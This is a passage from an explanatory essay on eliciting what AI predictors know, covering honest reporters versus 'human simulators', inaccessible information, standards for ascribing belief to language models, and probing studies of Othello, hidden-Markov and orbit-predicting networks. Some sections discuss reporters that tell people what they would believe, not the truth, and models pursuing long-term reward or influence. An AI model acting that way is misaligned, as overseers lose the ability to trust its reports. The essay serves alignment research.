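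c*(s′) = P(s | O(s) = O′(s′)).

A reporter that uses c* is a human simulator, one that states what the person judging the answer would believe.

Even the intended map loses information. If the AI models bacteria and the person has no such concept, c preserves the fact that Alice is sick but not the reason, so her illness seems random to the person. Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think it was probably manageable, because events that people cannot understand are dangerous only if they have consequences that people can understand.

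*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an unfinished exercise from a week's work with Christiano, sets the problem in a world simple enough to program. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either live or dead, and whether a cell is live at the next step depends on how many of its neighbours are live. The AI knows the rules and keeps track of every cell. The person sees a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 squares, each showing only how many cells are live in an area of 10⁷ by 10⁷, and gets a new picture every 10⁸ steps. The person thinks in terms of still life (which never changes), soup (which changes seemingly at random) and gliders (small patterns that travel diagonally).

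Part of the map from cells to concepts is easy. A reporter can check whether a region is still life by applying the rules once and seeing whether any cell changes. Each square contains 10¹⁴ cells, so this is another long calculation with short instructions. The indirect map fails for a soup that keeps its number of live cells constant, because the person sees steady numbers and infers still life. In the exercise, an adversary uses such a soup to get through walls that people believe are intact.

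A correct translation can also be hard to believe. The person has no concept of a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders, and sees it as soup, which produces a glider only now and then. If a gun is about to release a billion gliders, the direct translator has to forecast an event that is almost impossible under the person's model. Trainers who preferred answers that seemed likely to them would therefore penalise this correct translation.

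A more promising but still insufficient requirement is that translating a state and then advancing the human model gives the same result as advancing the AI's model and then translating. A map that translates everything into the empty grid meets this requirement, because an empty grid stays empty. A subtler map could use the predictable parts of the human model to build a computer that simulates the AI's entire world. Its translations would always meet the requirement, but nobody would recognise what they referred to. The right map also has to respect what people mean by words such as "soup", and the exercise gives no way to require that.

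### Facts the model could work out but has not

In a comment on Christiano's 2020 essay, a reader suggested training a second network to extract a model's beliefs. Trainers would choose a hidden fact y, generate an observation x from it, run the model on x, and train the second network to recover y from the result. They could grade its answers because they chose y. The reader compared this to research in which a network learns to map an animal's brain activity to what the animal sees. The reader added that the second network might also recover facts for which the model has all the relevant information but lacks the machinery to combine it.

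For example, suppose that a pressure sensor under the diamond sounds an alarm if the weight changes, and that the room contains 30 loose objects. The predictor stores the weight of each and uses the weights to forecast how the objects fall when someone knocks them over, so each weight is in the fourth row of the table. A thief could fool the sensor by replacing the diamond with a combination of objects that weighs exactly as much. The 31 weights, including the diamond's, determine whether such a combination exists, but there are 2³⁰ combinations to check, more than a billion. Cleverer methods need fewer steps, but the predictor has not taken any of those steps, so whether a matching combination exists is still in the first row.

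With enough examples, a second network might learn to answer the question, and the answer would be useful to the vault's owner. But the second network would be inferring it from the predictor's data, rather than reading out an answer the predictor had already computed.

### When a report becomes new inference

The length of the final step doesn't determine whether it is a report or a new inference. Going through 500 million positions to find the diamond is a report, because the predictor has already worked out what is at each position. Comparing u with v is a single operation, and it is also a report if the network computed d and then encoded it. If the network had computed u and v for other reasons and never computed d, the same comparison would be a small new inference. Christiano and colleagues note that, in the extreme case, a reporter with unlimited time could rederive everything the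 predictor worked out, starting from the same inputs.

One way to tell them apart is to change a value inside the predictor. In the vault calculation, the probability of tampering was 0.9 and the forecast probability of a picture with a diamond was 0.95. If researchers reduce the first number to 0.1, the forecast falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. A reporter that reads the stored value should now give a low probability of tampering. If it still gives 90%, its answer must come from somewhere else. A change in the answer proves less, because a human simulator that uses only the forecast might change its answer too. A reporter that reads the stored value also repeats the predictor's mistakes, whereas one that does its own inference could be right where the predictor is wrong.

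The reasons for trusting an answer depend on which kind it is, though an owner who only wants to keep the diamond may not care as long as the answer is true. The predictor's stored values have been tested against real footage many times, at least where its forecasts depend on them. Any inference that the reporter adds has been tested only on the cases that people could label.

Christiano and colleagues do not ask for new inference, and they mention that an honest reporter and a human simulator might both fail to answer a question that depends on breaking a code. They accept that people may argue about what a model "really knows", but would regard that as progress, because the training methods they considered fail in cases where there is little room for argument.

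### Standards for ascribing belief

Philosophers have tried to define more exactly what it means for a language model to "know", or at least "believe", something. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like. A representation can meet them to varying degrees.

Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs. Researchers can test this only on claims whose truth they already know, and many other properties go together with truth on such claims, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes that identified true sentences with over 80% accuracy on a set of common facts. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between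 40% and 60%, even for probes trained on other negated sentences, which showed that the probes were not detecting truth.

Coherence requires the representation to give consistent answers to related claims. Researchers can test this without knowing which claims are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is too weak on its own, because a representation of "most Westerners believe this" may be about as coherent as a representation of "this is true".

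Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. This matters most for facts that nobody can check, because uniformity would justify training a probe on facts that people can check and then using the probe on facts they can't. Herrmann and Levinstein cite some weak evidence against uniformity in the models of the time. In one study, the direction in the activations that separated true from false sentences about cities changed when the sentences were negated.

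The last requirement is use, which means the model relies on the representation to decide what to output. Researchers can test this by editing the representation. If they change the representation of "People" from plural to singular, for instance, a language model should become more likely to continue with "is" than "are". Beliefs are harder to test because their effects depend on the rest of the model's algorithm. For example, more accurate beliefs would help both a model that tries to tell the truth and one that tries to deceive, but the two would behave very differently.

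These requirements do not include being able to state the belief. Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that researchers could find stable beliefs from a language model's behaviour alone. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) gives one reason for doubt. Models often contradict themselves, and if a model only produces text, it is unclear which of its statements should count as the belief. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) is more optimistic. It tested whether ascribing beliefs to models helps predict their decisions in screening for kidney disease, in games of Werewolf and in forecasting the results of social science experiments. It found that the probabilities models state are relatively good measurements of their beliefs, especially for the most capable models. Other experiments have found gaps between what models compute and what they say.

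By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, we can reasonably say that the vault predictor believes someone will tamper with the camera, provided that its stored probability is usually accurate, fits with its other estimates and affects its forecasts. It can believe this even if it has no way to say so. If researchers needed a different method to read that probability for every kind of plan, the predictor would still keep track of tampering in some sense, but calling this a belief would do little to help them find out what it expects in a new case. The predictor knows what each of the 30 objects weighs, but it neither knows nor believes anything about whether any combination of them would match the diamond.

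## Kinds of unverifiable fact and what each one needs

A model that predicts checkable facts well may need something more to answer a question nobody can check, and what it needs depends largely on why people cannot check the answer. It may only have to run the same computation for longer, or it may have to translate what it has computed into human terms. It may also need knowledge that its training task did not require.

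| Why people cannot check | Example | What the answer mostly needs |
|---|---|---|
| It costs too much | Which of these 10,000 components have hidden cracks? | The same computation on more cases or for more steps |
| They have to wait | What will happen in a year? | The same computation for longer, and knowledge of slow changes |
| The condition never occurred | Would this patient have recovered without the drug? | The same computation with a different input, and knowledge of causes |
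| The physical state is hidden | Has someone tampered with the camera? | Translation |
| The state is in someone's mind | What is Alice thinking? | Translation, and sometimes missing knowledge |
| There is no single answer | Does Alice really want the job? | A choice between several true descriptions |

These kinds overlap. For instance, an engineer can find a hidden crack in a component by cutting it open, so the crack is both a hidden physical state and a fact that is costly to check.

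### Facts too costly to check

Suppose a model inspects the 10,000 components, and the engineers can check its prediction about a component only by destroying that component. They can still cut open 300 chosen at random. If the model was right about all 300, it is probably right about at least 99% of the rest, because a model that was wrong about 1% would pass this test only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). But if the engineers can only cut open small components, they have to assume that the model is as accurate on large ones. Researchers have tested a similar kind of transfer, from easy questions to hard ones.

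Other answers take a lot of work to check because they involve many steps. A model that can check one step of an argument can check a thousand by repeating the same computation. But if it is right about each step with probability 0.999, and its errors are independent, it gets all thousand right only 37% of the time.

Human reasoning has the same problem. In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah wrote that he often thinks about making AI safe by approximating what a person would say after thinking for a long time. He noted that this assumes human reasoning still works well when repeated over long periods. He thought AI reasoning would probably hold up in the same way, in which case the main danger would be that AI systems reason well in pursuit of the wrong goals.

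Repetition helps less when nobody can divide the question into steps. Christiano's example is an intuition that one tower of cards is more stable than another. Someone may have little evidence for it except that such intuitions have usually been right. Christiano had proposed iterated amplification, in which, roughly, people answer hard questions by splitting them among many copies of an AI assistant. He expected that people using this method would eventually encounter knowledge that it never produces. His examples included which technologies are valuable and whether someone is manipulating you. The answers may depend on features inside a model that only trial and error has tested.

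### Facts people can check only later

A simulator that works out tomorrow's state of the world from today's can work out next year's by repeating the calculation 365 times. The part that turns a state into a picture or a table will work on next year's state too. Christiano contrasted this with a model of Alice's mind, which would still need a separate way to describe her thoughts, because running the model for longer only produces more of what she will say.

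He has good reasons to doubt long-range forecasts. The simplest model that forecasts one day ahead may not be an accurate simulation. For example, a rule that tomorrow will be like today often does well for a day but badly for a year. Even a real simulation may have small errors that grow. An error that grows by 2% a day will be more than a thousand times as large after a year.

A model trained to forecast one day ahead may also ignore slow changes. Suppose a machine part loses 0.1% of its strength every day. A model that treats the strength as constant is off by only 0.1% after one day, so training does little to correct it. After a year, the part has only 69% of its strength left. Running the same computation for longer gives the wrong answer because the model lacks the rate of loss, which it hardly needed for one-day forecasts.

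*Introduction to inaccessible information*, a post that explains Christiano's essay, mentions a possible check on long-term hurricane forecasts. People who trust a short-term weather forecaster could extrapolate from its forecasts and compare the result with the long-term forecast. If the two disagree, at least one must be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both models might have missed the same slow change.

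### The dispute over transfer

One reader of Christiano's essay did not see why he counted facts obtained by transfer as accessible, since the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right might give false or misleading answers to everything else. Christiano replied that he counts such facts only if the model's answers are right or at least give real evidence, and he sketched a definition he called "more formal but less correct".

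The definition treats a question as a function f, which assigns an answer to every possible world. "Is Alice happy?" has the answer "yes" in a world where she is happy and says she is fine, and "no" in a world where she is unhappy but says the same thing. "What will Alice say?" has the same answer in both. An encoding R turns each question into a label R(f) that a model can take as input. Let w be the real world, and let g be the simplest function that gives the right answer for every question already known to be accessible:

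g(R(f)) = f(w).

A further question f\* is then accessible by transfer if there are an encoding R and an input r\* for which

g(r\*) = f\*(w).

In other words, the simplest function that fits the accessible answers also outputs the right answer to the new question.

For example, suppose a lake is 100 cm deep and falls by 1 cm a day. The label for a question about the depth on day k is the number k, and trainers can check days 1 to 7. The simplest function that fits is presumably 100 − k, which gives 70 cm for day 30 and 10 cm for day 90. But on day 60 someone closes a gate, and the lake stays at 40 cm. The forecast for day 30 is right and the one for day 90 is wrong, so only the first should count as accessible.

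Read literally, the definition counts both. It allows r\* to be any input, and the function outputs 40 for the input 60, which happens to be the right depth for day 90. The same substitution makes every yes-or-no question accessible once one question with the answer "yes" and one with the answer "no" are accessible. An obvious fix is to assign each question's label before anyone knows the answers. Day 90 must then keep the label 90, so its depth is no longer accessible.

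The repair does not answer the reader's objection. At the end of the first week, the trainers have two forecasts, 70 cm and 10 cm. Both look plausible, and nothing in the trainers' data shows which is right. The reader argued in a second comment that even correct transfer is in a sense inaccessible if people cannot tell it from incorrect transfer, so they would need a separate reason to trust it, such as a strong guarantee of robustness. Trainers can collect some evidence by training on days 1 to 4 and testing on days 5 to 7, but this would not warn them about the gate.

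So the definition sorts facts by whether the model gets them right, not by whether anyone has reason to believe the model. Christiano came close to admitting this in his reply. He also considered requiring that the evidence itself be accessible, and added that "you can see why it's hard to be formal".

The definition is still useful for Christiano's argument about danger, because an AI system can pursue a goal even if no person can confirm that its forecasts are right. He suggested that a model trained to forecast its total reward (the score it receives in training) over the next 50 minutes might also be able to forecast it over the next 50 years. If that failed, the model might still forecast some other quantity that happened to be natural in its own representation. Almost any long-term goal that benefits from gaining influence could make an AI dangerous, whereas people who want an AI to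 promote human flourishing need one particular quantity to be accessible. The reader accepted a version of this argument, agreeing that if many people relied on transfer and hoped it worked, those whose values happened to transfer would have an advantage, but human values seemed less likely to transfer than most.

### Counterfactuals

The vault predictor takes a plan as input, so we can ask what would have happened under another plan by running it again with that plan. This should work about as well as its ordinary forecasts, as long as the other plan resembles those the system has tried. A model trained only on observations may do worse. It might forecast rain from the number of people carrying umbrellas, and then wrongly predict that the day would have been dry if everyone had left their umbrella at home. To do better, it would need to represent what causes what, which it did not need for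 its forecasts.

Randomised experiments provide some of this knowledge, but only about groups. Suppose half of patients recover if given a drug, and half recover if not. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or half the patients may recover only if they take it and the other half only if they don't. A patient who took the drug and recovered would have recovered anyway in the first case, but not in the second. Nobody can both give a patient the drug and withhold it, so a perfect forecaster of trial results has the same loss in either case. Trial results alone are therefore not enough for a model to predict whether that patient would have recovered anyway, though a model that had also learned a great deal about the patient's biology might be able to.

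Some counterfactuals also need a clearer question. One reader of Christiano's essay proposed measuring people's resources by how well they could achieve a wide range of goals on average. The reader pointed out that this measure depends on how well people could pursue goals they will never pursue. Before a model could report it, someone would have to decide what "could" means. Christiano agreed that access to this quantity would be progress, although it would leave out people's safety and whether someone was interfering with their deliberation, among other things.

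### Hidden physical states

If people's observations depend on a hidden physical state, the main thing missing is usually a translation into terms people understand. Christiano gives the example of scientists inferring that electrons exist from the behaviour of larger objects. A theory may also include claims, such as one about the mass of the Higgs boson, that mean nothing to people who do not know the theory. He was not very worried about scientific theories, because they are usually simple enough for people to learn. He was more worried about large collections of learned intuitions, which nobody can study in the same way.

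*Introduction to inaccessible information* describes a harder case. Someone asks an AI why Alice is coughing, and the cause is an exotic nanobot that is missing from the human model of the world. A reporter that maps the AI's observations straight to human concepts would say only that Alice is sick. According to the post, a better answer would be that she is sick because of something the reporter cannot express, that this cause will confuse ordinary diagnosis, and that it might be a sign of a technological catastrophe.

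A commenter on that post found all such examples a bit like cheating, because people cannot name the information they are missing if it does not fit human ways of understanding the world. The commenter would first design a system that represents the thing people want at all. Nanobots do seem too easy an example, since "tiny machines" would tell Alice's doctor a good deal. But a reporter can also describe an unnamed thing by its effects, as the post's preferred answer does, and a doctor might need the warning about diagnosis more than the name. The commenter's point does show that trainers cannot ask about everything that matters, so the reporter would have to volunteer some facts.

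### Mental states

Translating a mind involves a difficulty that the vault does not have, because information in a mind can be accessible for some purposes and inaccessible for others. The philosophers Elga and Rayo give the example of Jack, who rarely sees his neighbour Beatrice Ogden. He cannot remember the name of the person in apartment 23-H when someone asks for it, but if they ask how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately replies that she is the person in 23-H.

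A model that predicts Jack's replies has to get both of these right. A reporter would then have trouble answering "Does Jack know who lives in 23-H?", because either "yes" or "no" would lead someone to expect the wrong reply from Jack to one of the questions. The reporter would do better to say which questions Jack can answer.

Some thoughts have no observable effect. If Alice imagines a tune for a few seconds and then forgets it, a model may be able to predict what she says without ever representing the tune. If it doesn't represent the tune, translating the model's representations better would not help a reporter name it.

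People may also want some of their mental states to stay private. One of Christiano's readers said he would much prefer a model that could predict when he would need medical supplies but could not answer questions about his thoughts. If researchers found a reliable way to get such answers, some people would have good reason to object to its use on models of themselves.

### Questions without a single answer

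Another reader thought that Christiano's essay treated two problems as one. A fact may be inaccessible because it takes a lot of work to find out, or because the question has no unique answer. If it is really impossible to tell what Alice is thinking, the reader argued, then a picture of the world in which that question has one answer probably does not fit very well, and people should not assume that there is a hidden fact about what she is really thinking. On this view, people should want an AI that works out what would be relevant and helpful to say.

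The argument is plausible for Alice but does not work in general. If someone rolled a die on an otherwise empty ship and the ship then sank, nobody could ever find out which number came up, even though one of them did. Similarly, the diamond is either in the vault or not, however good the tampering. So being unable to check an answer is poor evidence that there isn't one, and a reporter that treated every difficult question as indeterminate would be useless to the vault's owner.

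A reporter can be honest even when a question has no determinate answer. Suppose the model predicts that Alice would accept a job offer with probability 0.8 on a Monday and 0.3 on a Friday, after a tiring week. There may be no single answer to whether she really wants the job, but it is true that her answer would depend on the day, and false that she would refuse every offer. The reporter can state what holds on every reasonable interpretation of the question and say where the interpretations differ.

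A further comment on the essay pointed out that a model told to respond honestly must still decide which true statements to make, how precisely to make them, and what context and caveats to include. Even an honest reporter therefore needs some idea of what its listener wants to know, which it may use to choose between true statements but not to decide whether a statement is true.

A probability is the wrong way to express indeterminacy because it implies that there is a definite fact, as when the vault predictor gives the diamond a 10% chance of being there. If a reporter gave a 55% chance that Alice wants the job, people would reasonably assume that she either does or does not, and that more evidence would settle which. The reporter needs another way to indicate that the question has no single answer. But trainers often cannot check whether that is true either, so they might end up rewarding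 a reporter that gives this response whenever a definite answer would be unwelcome.

The same difficulty affects asking what a person would conclude after long reflection. Christiano wanted people to reach the correct moral conclusions, not just to believe they had. If a person would reach the same conclusion whatever order they heard the arguments in, a model might find it by running its simulation of that person for longer. If the order changed the conclusion, a longer simulation would only show where one order leads, and someone would still have to decide which order should count.

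## Whether trained networks compute the hidden facts behind their predictions

The argument for shared computation assumes that a network can forecast well across many situations only by inferring hidden variables, and that the inferred values are then present in its activations. Researchers can test both assumptions in small artificial worlds. They write the program that produces the data, so they know the hidden variable at every moment, while the network sees only the program's output.

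### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. A move is legal only if it traps at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A list of the moves so far doesn't show which discs are now black, so one has to replay the game to find out.

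Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on such lists. The vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square where a player can place a disc. Each network's only task was to predict the next move, and it received no rules, no picture of the board and no information about which squares are neighbours. One network learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another learned from roughly 100,000 championship games, and its top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time. The rate for an untrained network was 93.29%.

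The network had not simply memorised games. Othello has four possible opening moves, and Li and colleagues trained another copy of the network on 20 million games that left out one of these openings. Its error rate on new games was still only 0.02%.

The hidden variable is the board, or whether each square is black, white or empty. Linear probes on the network trained with random games got at least 20% of the squares wrong, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes on an untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer got only 1.7% wrong when it read the network's best layer. Such a probe can do some computing of its own, but it apparently could not work out the board from the moves by itself, because the same kind of probe got over 25% wrong on an untrained network, whose activations also depend on the moves.

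A probe may find information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also edited the activations until the probe classified one square as a different colour. They repeated the edit in each later layer. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones as errors. Over 1,000 positions, the predictions averaged 0.12 errors with the edit and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 cases, where the altered board could not occur in any legal game, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves, even for boards that cannot have appeared in training.

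### Later work on the Othello network

Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board in a nonlinear form. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that this conclusion depended on labelling the discs as black or white. A linear probe trained to tell whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent got 99.6% of the squares right, compared with about 75% for a linear probe trained on black and white.

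Linear probes cannot read a disc's colour for the same reason as in the earlier example of a diamond stored as two numbers, u and v. The colour depends on whether two values match, which no linear probe can test. If black moves on odd turns, a disc is black when it belongs to the current player on an odd turn or to the opponent on an even one. The network's variables suit its task because the rules are the same for both players. The researchers' choice of variables made the representation look complicated, so this is a mild case of ontology mismatch.

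Using the right variables made the model's representation of the board much simpler to edit. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding a single vector to the activations in each layer, with an average of 0.10 errors.

They also found that the network sometimes predicts the correct moves before it works out the board. For each position, they compared the earliest layer where the probe got the whole board right with the earliest layer where the predicted moves were all correct. From about halfway through the game, the correct moves often appeared before the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. Late in the game, few squares are empty, and a move to any one of them is more likely to be legal. The network may therefore use a shortcut, such as checking whether a square is empty and which discs surround it.

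Editing the network's representation of the board still worked in the second half of the game, with an average of 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit, so the network probably combines several methods. The probe also becomes less accurate late in the game. Nanda and colleagues could not tell whether the network relies less on the board because it has a shortcut, or learned a shortcut because it has trouble computing the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) again presented results from models trained on Othello games as evidence that language models learn the game's rules rather than merely memorise patterns. A network could learn the rules and still use shortcuts in some positions.

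In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello networks rely on the board when they learn a new task. They assigned each board a random label, 0 or 1, fine-tuned a network on 100 labelled examples and looked at its answers for other games. They repeated this with 100 different sets of labels. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer for two lists of moves that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for lists that lead to different boards.

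A transformer trained on Othello moves scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A transformer with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so by this measure learning to predict moves had not helped. The trained network was worse at separating boards that allow the same next moves (0.46) than boards that allow different ones (0.63). When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to output the board itself, it often produced a wrong board that allowed the same legal moves as the correct one.

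Another experiment suggests that these results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to identify which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer that had learned to predict moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch. Predicting moves had evidently taught it a lot about the board, but what it had learned was not a good basis for every new question, especially when few labelled examples were available. People who train a reporter on a small number of checkable cases could have the same difficulty.

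### Beliefs about a hidden state

In Othello, the moves determine the board exactly, but someone who predicts Alice's words or a camera's pictures can usually work out only probabilities. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) studied this situation with hidden Markov models in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it outputs a symbol and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees only the symbols.

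The best possible observer keeps a belief η, which is a list of probabilities, one for each hidden state. After seeing a symbol x, the observer updates it with Bayes' rule:

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

The entry in row i and column j of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the probability that a machine in state i outputs x and moves to state j. **1** is a column of ones, and dividing by ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1** makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

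One of their examples is a machine that outputs 0, then 1, then a random digit, then repeats. Suppose an observer starts watching at an unknown point. If the first two digits are 0 and 1, the next digit must be the random one. If they are 1 and 0, the machine is equally likely to be about to output its fixed 0 or its fixed 1. The next digit is 0 with probability 0.5 in both cases, but the observer's beliefs about the machine's position lead to different predictions for the digit after that. That digit is certain to be 0 in the first case and has a probability of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of being 0 in the second.

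Distinguishing these two cases helps a network trained only to predict the next digit, because the difference will affect its loss one digit later. A recurrent network reads one symbol at a time and has to carry everything forward in its internal state. For such networks, there is a proof that the best possible predictor must keep all such distinctions. It is less clear whether this holds for transformers, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols at every step. In principle, it could work out the distinction only when it affects the next prediction.

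In their first experiment, Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on the output of a machine with three hidden states and three symbols. The correct beliefs about which state the machine is in consist of three probabilities, and they form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from the 64 activations in the last layer to these probabilities, and its output closely matched the fractal. The match held for inputs they had not used to fit the map. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief belonged to which input, so the regression alone did not produce the pattern.

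The second machine outputs two random digits, followed by a 1 if they differ and a 0 if they are the same. Its output can lead to 36 different beliefs about its state, many of which give the same forecast for the next digit. Shai and colleagues measured the distances between the network's representations of these beliefs, then compared them with the distances between the correct beliefs and the distances between the next-digit forecasts. The R², which is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no linear relationship, was 0.95 for the beliefs and 0.31 for the forecasts. So the network represented distinctions that it did not need to predict the next digit.

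However, Shai and colleagues could recover these beliefs only by combining the activations of all layers. The last layer had lost many of the distinctions, presumably because it only has to predict the next digit. A reporter attached only to the last layer might therefore miss a hidden fact computed in an earlier layer. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) notes that the same arrangement of beliefs also appears in recurrent networks.

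This is probably the best evidence that predictors infer hidden variables, but the machines had only three to five hidden states. Real text would involve far more states than a network has room for, so the network would have to compress its beliefs. Shai and colleagues also did not edit the activations, so they have not shown that the network uses the beliefs as the formula describes.

Under the theory, a network need not represent every hidden variable. Infinitely many machines can produce the same symbols with the same probabilities, and Shai and colleagues expect a network to represent beliefs about the smallest of them. Suppose the machine that outputs 0, 1 and a random digit also has a lamp that switches on and off at random and never affects the digits. The full machine then has six states instead of three, but representing the lamp would not help a network predict the digits. Similarly,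 the diamond's presence does not affect the images from a perfectly tampered camera, so representing it would not help a network predict them.

Vafa and colleagues' tests included a simple case in which the theory does predict that the network distinguishes hidden states. A marker moves along a row of five positions, one step left or right at a time, and sometimes stays put. The three middle positions allow the same next moves but differ in which moves are possible later. Transformers trained on this task always predicted legal moves, yet after fine-tuning they were worse at separating positions with the same legal next moves (0.63) than positions with different ones (0.71). This may be because fine-tuning relied mostly on the late layers, where some distinctions had already disappeared, but the experiments don't test that explanation.

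### Orbits and forces

Flint imagined a network that predicts the planets accurately and has presumably discovered gravity. Vafa and colleagues have now trained a real network to predict planetary motion, a transformer with 109 million parameters, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It received the planets' positions at regular intervals and had to predict the next ones. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. When it continued an orbit for 100 steps from its own predictions, its average squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets don't move.

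The hidden variable was the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the network to output this force, giving it the correct answer at 1% of the points on the orbits of the eight planets in our solar system. It predicted the force poorly at the remaining points.

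They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. They looked for the law behind its answers with symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's law. One was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass. For comparison, they gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a simple method that estimates the force from the two most similar known cases. Symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from that method's answers every time.

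The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the simple method received the planet's mass as an input, while the network could predict orbits almost perfectly without estimating it. The simulated planets do not attract each other and are too light to move their star noticeably, so a planet's mass has almost no effect on its orbit. Doubling the mass doubles the star's pull on the planet, but it also doubles the force needed to produce the same acceleration.

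But the missing mass can't fully explain the network's poor results. For the eight planets in our solar system, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the mass from the problem. The network only had to work out the direction of the star and how the force changes with distance, and it still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other. This time the formula was m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

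Three language models from mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) were given a version of the task. Each saw an orbit of 450 points with the force values for 10 of them, without being told that the values were forces, and most of its estimates for the other points were poor. All three models could surely have stated Newton's law if asked. Failing this test therefore shows that a model did not apply a law to a new task when it had only a few examples, but it does not prove that the law is absent from the model.

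### Two kinds of orbit predictor

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had rounded each coordinate to one of 7,000 values, and the network started training with an unrelated random vector for each value. Nothing in the input indicated that value 3,000 lies next to value 3,001. After training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues argue that a network without an accurate map of positions cannot compute distances, let alone forces. This may overstate the problem, since they tested only the input vectors. Later layers could contain a better map, and the network did predict positions very accurately.

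They then trained transformers that took coordinates as ordinary numbers, on ideal elliptical orbits around a star of fixed mass. To stop small errors from building up, they added noise to the input positions during training. What linear probes could read from the activations depended on how many past positions the network could see:

| Positions visible to the network | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
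|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

A little mechanics explains the first row. If no force acts on a planet, it keeps moving in a straight line at a constant speed, so its next position is twice its current position minus the previous one. With a force, the next position is approximately

**r**(t + Δt) ≈ 2**r**(t) − **r**(t − Δt) + (Δt)²**a**,

where **a** is the acceleration, or the force divided by the planet's mass. A network that sees only two positions gets the first two terms almost for free and has to compute the last one. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue along it, as Kepler did before Newton found the law of gravity.

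The network that could use 100 positions also made better forecasts, because fitting a curve to many points reduces the effect of noise in any one of them. So the better predictor represented the force less precisely. This counts against a strong version of the second premise, that the most accurate forecasts come from representing the underlying cause. It counts less against a weaker version, because both networks represented something real about the orbit that nobody had given them.

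These results do not fully answer Vafa and colleagues. Liu and colleagues used probes and did not test whether their two-position network could learn to report forces from a few examples. They also did not edit the activations to check whether the network uses the force it represents. The star's mass was fixed, so the force per unit of planet mass depended only on the current position, and the network had less to infer. Vafa and colleagues mention an earlier network that recovered the law of gravity from orbital data, but its designers had built Newton's laws of motion into it.

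### What the world-model theorems prove

These networks were small and had narrow tasks. A more capable system might have to represent its environment even if its designers did nothing to encourage this, and two theorems support this idea under strong assumptions. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that can solve a decision task robustly must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data. The result holds for every architecture and training method.

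"Robustly" here means that the agent must respond to every change in the environment with the best possible policy. Friedl and colleagues, who build on this result, describe the agent as a map from changes to policies. For example, their weather reporter's wind gauge might jam and always show "no wind". If the reporter's score depends on the actual wind, it should stop repeating the reading and estimate the wind from the other measurements. To respond well to every such fault, it needs information about how the actual weather influences each instrument.

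Good choices can reveal what an agent has learned. Suppose an agent can leave the diamond in the vault, where it is safe with probability P, or send it to a bank, where it is safe with probability c. We vary c by changing the bank's security, and we tell the agent the value of c. An agent that always makes the best choice keeps the diamond in the vault when c is below P and sends it to the bank when c is above P, so the value of c at which it switches reveals P. An agent with no accurate estimate of P in any form would make the wrong choice for some values of c.

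Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *General agents contain world models*. They showed that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals in an environment whose state it observes must have learned a model of that environment, meaning the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. They give an algorithm for recovering these probabilities from the agent's behaviour. They also proved that an agent that looks only one step ahead can be optimal without learning them. If one key opens a door 90% of the time and another 60% of the time, such an agent only has to prefer the first key. Longer goals require the agent to know more about the probabilities. For instance, someone could ask an agent to try the first key 100 times and bet beforehand on whether the door will open at most k times or more than k times. The better bet changes when k reaches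 90, so an agent that bets correctly for every k must have a good estimate of the probability that the key works.

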